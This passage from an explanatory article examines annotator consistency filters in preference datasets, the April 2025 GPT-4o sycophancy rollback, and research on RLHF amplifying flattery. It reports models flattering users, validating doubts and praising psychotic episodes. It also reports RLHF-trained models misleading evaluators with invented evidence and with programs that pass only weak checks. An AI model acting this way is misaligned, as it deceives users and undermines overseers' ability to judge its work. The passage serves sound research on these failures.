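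- **A genuine preference.** It stays much the same over time and when the wording changes.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling these apart by repeating questions later, rewording them, reversing the order of the answers, and asking related questions. None of these tests would detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer means "informative".

The examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had scored identical answers from the same model at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 cases to having no opinion and 14 to preferences made up on the spot. But they looked only at inconsistent ratings, so these counts can't show how common either problem is. They also classified the cases using their own view of what people could plausibly care about, and an identical answer,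 such as a greeting, might deserve different scores at different points in a conversation.

The paper's estimates of how common inconsistency is aren't very useful. Its main table lists 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM, while an appendix lists 24,138 out of 43,933 at the same similarity threshold. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts and answers. In most of the others the answers differed, so giving them different scores was not inconsistent.

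A second dataset, PluriHarms, shows more clearly why the direction of an inconsistency matters. 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, and some prompts made the same request in different words. On two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were nearly equal (48 and 49) because the differences went in both directions. On two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave ratings that far apart, and the average fell from 80 to 65. More ratings would average out the differences on the app question but would not remove the 15-point gap on the reactor request.

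### Whom does the consistency filter remove?

The most striking claim in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The filter doesn't use repeated questions. It groups prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculates for each annotator

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / variance of ratings in random groups of prompts

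A value of 0 means the person gave every prompt in the theme the same score, and 1 means the theme made no difference to the scores. The researchers split the annotators at the median, so the filter removes half of them rather than a few unreliable ones.

The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing either half would move the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points, though the abstract presents the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering.

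The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The researchers don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts. They may have added them together, since 28 out of 150 prompts would be 18.7%. In that case, drawing only from the more consistent half changed about 11% of verdicts.

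Even a smaller effect would matter, because it shifts ratings in one direction. If the inconsistent annotators were only erratic, removing them would leave a prompt with an average rating of 47 near 47. If they are also more lenient, removing them raises the average to about 54, and the prompt now counts as harmful. The choice of filter therefore also affects how strict the reward model will be.

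The filter makes the verdict stricter, but not necessarily better. An annotator might give 5 to a question about how schools store grades and 95 to a request for a stranger's home address. Both concern privacy, so the filter counts this person as inconsistent, even if they would give the same ratings tomorrow. Someone who gives 80 to anything that mentions privacy passes. The filter therefore favours people who judge by topic over people who judge by detail. Those it removes might look more lenient because they notice that many prompts on alarming topics are harmless.

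So the filter could well remove people with sincere views, including unusual ones. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for caution more generally, on the grounds that annotators usually give their best judgement and several answers can be correct.

True repeats would be fairer, because an annotator with unusual but stable preferences would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Twenty repeats give a standard error of about ten percentage points on one person's consistency, which is enough to identify someone who answers almost at random but not to rank the others. Annotators who happened to get harder pairs would also look less consistent.

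Repeats are more informative about a whole project. About 500 would measure average consistency to within about two percentage points and would cost $2,500 to $10,000 at Lambert's prices. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators by consistency produces a better reward model.

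## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings that rewarded flattery

Checking annotators for consistency can't remove a preference that nearly everyone shares. Liking praise and agreement may be such a preference, and it seems to have affected ChatGPT in April 2025, when the chatbot had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right.

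OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared almost at once, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail.

### What changed, and what the tests showed

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to memory, fresher data and better use of user feedback. One was an extra reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings aren't quite preference labels, because the user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. OpenAI doesn't say how it turned them into a reward or how much weight it gave them.

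The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users. Four OpenAI employees said that people preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times.

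Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to positive results from users and released the update, a decision it now describes as wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn version's replies had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In one experiment described in The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, they praised acute psychotic episodes.

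### How much OpenAI attributes to the ratings

OpenAI first said only that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later gave an "early assessment" that each of the update's changes may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback "likely" amplified the shift, because it can sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, makes the stronger claim that OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

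The ratings may therefore have done harm both by diluting the main signal and by pushing the model directly towards agreement. OpenAI doesn't say how large either effect was. The obvious test would be to retrain the model with every change except the thumbs signal, but neither account reports such a test.

The A/B tests are separate evidence that user judgements can miss sycophancy, since users liked the version that OpenAI later withdrew. They may have liked it for reasons other than flattery, such as its fresher data, but the tests still did not reveal the sycophancy.

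### A bonus for flattery

A small extension of the Bradley-Terry model shows why more ratings wouldn't have helped. Suppose that people judge answers by quality but add a bonus, b, for flattery. With enough labels, the reward model learns

score = quality + b · flattery

where flattery is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for an honest one. Say the honest answer is better by 1 point and flattery earns 1.5. The flattering answer then leads by 0.5 and wins σ(0.5), or 62%, of the votes. As with any error that annotators share, more votes only make the wrong verdict look more certain. Random flips only shrink a reward gap, whereas a shared bonus can reverse it.

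| Flattery bonus | Votes for the flattering answer | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 53% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 3 | 88% | 79% |

Agreement is 53% when the bonus is 0.5 and most people choose correctly, and it is also 53% when the bonus is 1.5 and most choose wrongly. It is highest in the bottom row, where the bias is worst, so a team that measured only agreement would think its labels had improved. Repeating the questions wouldn't help either, because people who like flattery will mostly like it again. Averaging their answers leaves the error in place, as it did with the harm ratings that shifted in one direction when a request was reworded.

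### How training amplifies a small bias

A 62% share of the votes sounds like a mild bias, but the policy can end up flattering far more often than that. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a known result about RLHF. If training finds the best possible balance between the reward and the KL penalty, the policy's probability of writing an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to

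π₀(y given x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If every flattering answer scores 0.5 more than every honest one, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5/β). A model that starts out flattering in 20% of its answers would end up doing so in 40% with β at 0.5, 65% with β at 0.25, and 97% with β at 0.1. Flattery stays rare if the starting model rarely flatters and the penalty is strong. With β at 0.5, a share of 1% rises only to about 3%.

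Real scores vary within each group, so training can make flattery more common even when flattering answers score lower on average. Suppose all honest answers score 0, while 90% of flattering answers score −0.5 and the other 10% score 2. Flattering answers then average −0.25. If they start as 20% of answers, training with β at 10 reduces that share very slightly. With β at 0.5, training raises it to 59%, because the policy concentrates on the few flattering answers that score very well. A developer who compared only the average scores would miss this.

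To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user also states a belief. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to correct them, then scored all the answers with open reward models trained on human preferences.

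These reward models usually scored corrections higher, but sycophantic answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N chose sycophantic answers more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

The 30% to 40% figure is rough. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts, and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth of tone. At least one of the prompts, "What is your favorite color?", has no factual answer to correct. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters, so the share may be quite different for the ones companies use.

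### When people can't tell that an answer is wrong

Flattery is easy to notice once someone looks for it, but a bias towards answers that merely sound right is harder to catch because the people checking the policy share it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training would exploit this bias.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both datasets have reliable answers, so the researchers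 could check whether both the evaluators and the models were right. They used 250 questions for each task and paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

They trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other from votes in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human labels for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

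| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Someone who relied on human approval would have concluded that all three models had improved.

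Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the evaluators in the first row went from slightly better than chance to worse than chance. That row also shows that untimed labels didn't prevent the problem.

Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's full tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3%, but evaluators could more easily see that it was wrong.

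Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on whether answers were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem probably came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The time limits matter a good deal, because nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, and an evaluator with an hour would presumably catch more errors. The models were also small, and the programming reward was crude enough to be easy to exploit. But many people who rate chatbot answers spend less than three minutes and rarely have a reference answer to check against.

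### What user ratings can and can't correct

User ratings still have advantages. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users rated one answer each, OpenAI would collect 500,000 ratings a week, more than a third of what Meta's annotators produced for Llama 2 in 14 batches. The prompts come from real use, and the person rating the answer knows what they wanted. Users can also tell whether a suggested fix worked on their computer, which a hired annotator can't. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

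The usual objection is that many users click carelessly, and Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, offer a way to deal with that. Their method shows each user pairs of answers from two different models, one stronger than the other. If p is the share of people who would prefer the stronger model's answer, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

1/2 + η · (p − 1/2)

A user with an η of 1 chooses as the population would, and a user with an η of 0 chooses at random. If p is 0.74 on average, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's answer 37 times out of 50, while a user with an η of 0.2 picks it about 27 times. The method estimates each user's η from such counts and drops the least attentive users.

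In simulations with 400 users and 50 choices each, keeping only the top 80% of users raised the trained policy's win rate over the starting model by 1 to 6 points. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then can't be told apart. A reward model simulated the attentive users, so the experiment doesn't show how well the formula fits real people.

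Careless clicking of this kind flips labels at random, at a rate of (1 − η)/2. The method can reduce that noise, but it doesn't model a bias that users share. If the stronger model also flatters more, users who enjoy flattery will choose its answers most reliably, so the filter will keep them and remove those who resist flattery. If the stronger model is more honest, the filter will tend to remove users who fall for flattery, which would help if they were a minority. If nearly everyone likes flattery, most of the remaining users will like it too.

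People rating answers to their own questions may be especially prone to this error. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat will think an answer that agrees with them is accurate. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but haven't tested, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Having someone else rate the answer would help when the two people don't share the belief, but not when the misconception is common or when raters find a supportive answer kinder.

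### What has changed since

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) adds that the company "changed how we use feedback" and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It gives no details, so it's unclear whether OpenAI kept using thumbs ratings in training in some form.

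OpenAI also began training directly against sycophancy, by scoring answers for it and using the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests with real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o. In the system card, OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same grader for the training reward and the test scores. If it did, part of the improvement could come from the models learning to satisfy that grader rather than becoming less sycophantic.

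A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs has some theoretical support. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. When every flattering answer leads by 0.5, that penalty is 0.5, and it only keeps flattery at the starting model's 20%. In the example above, the honest answer was really better by 1, so a developer would have to subtract the full bonus of 1.5 to recover the true preference, but can't work out the size of the bonus from votes alone. The penalty also needs a detector that can recognise when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

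Developers were still working on the problem in late 2026. PCWPlus.hu's *Egy korszak véget ér* reported in October that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when warranted. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots first rejected obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, but gave in after several rounds of pushback. The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes since the researchers ran the study.
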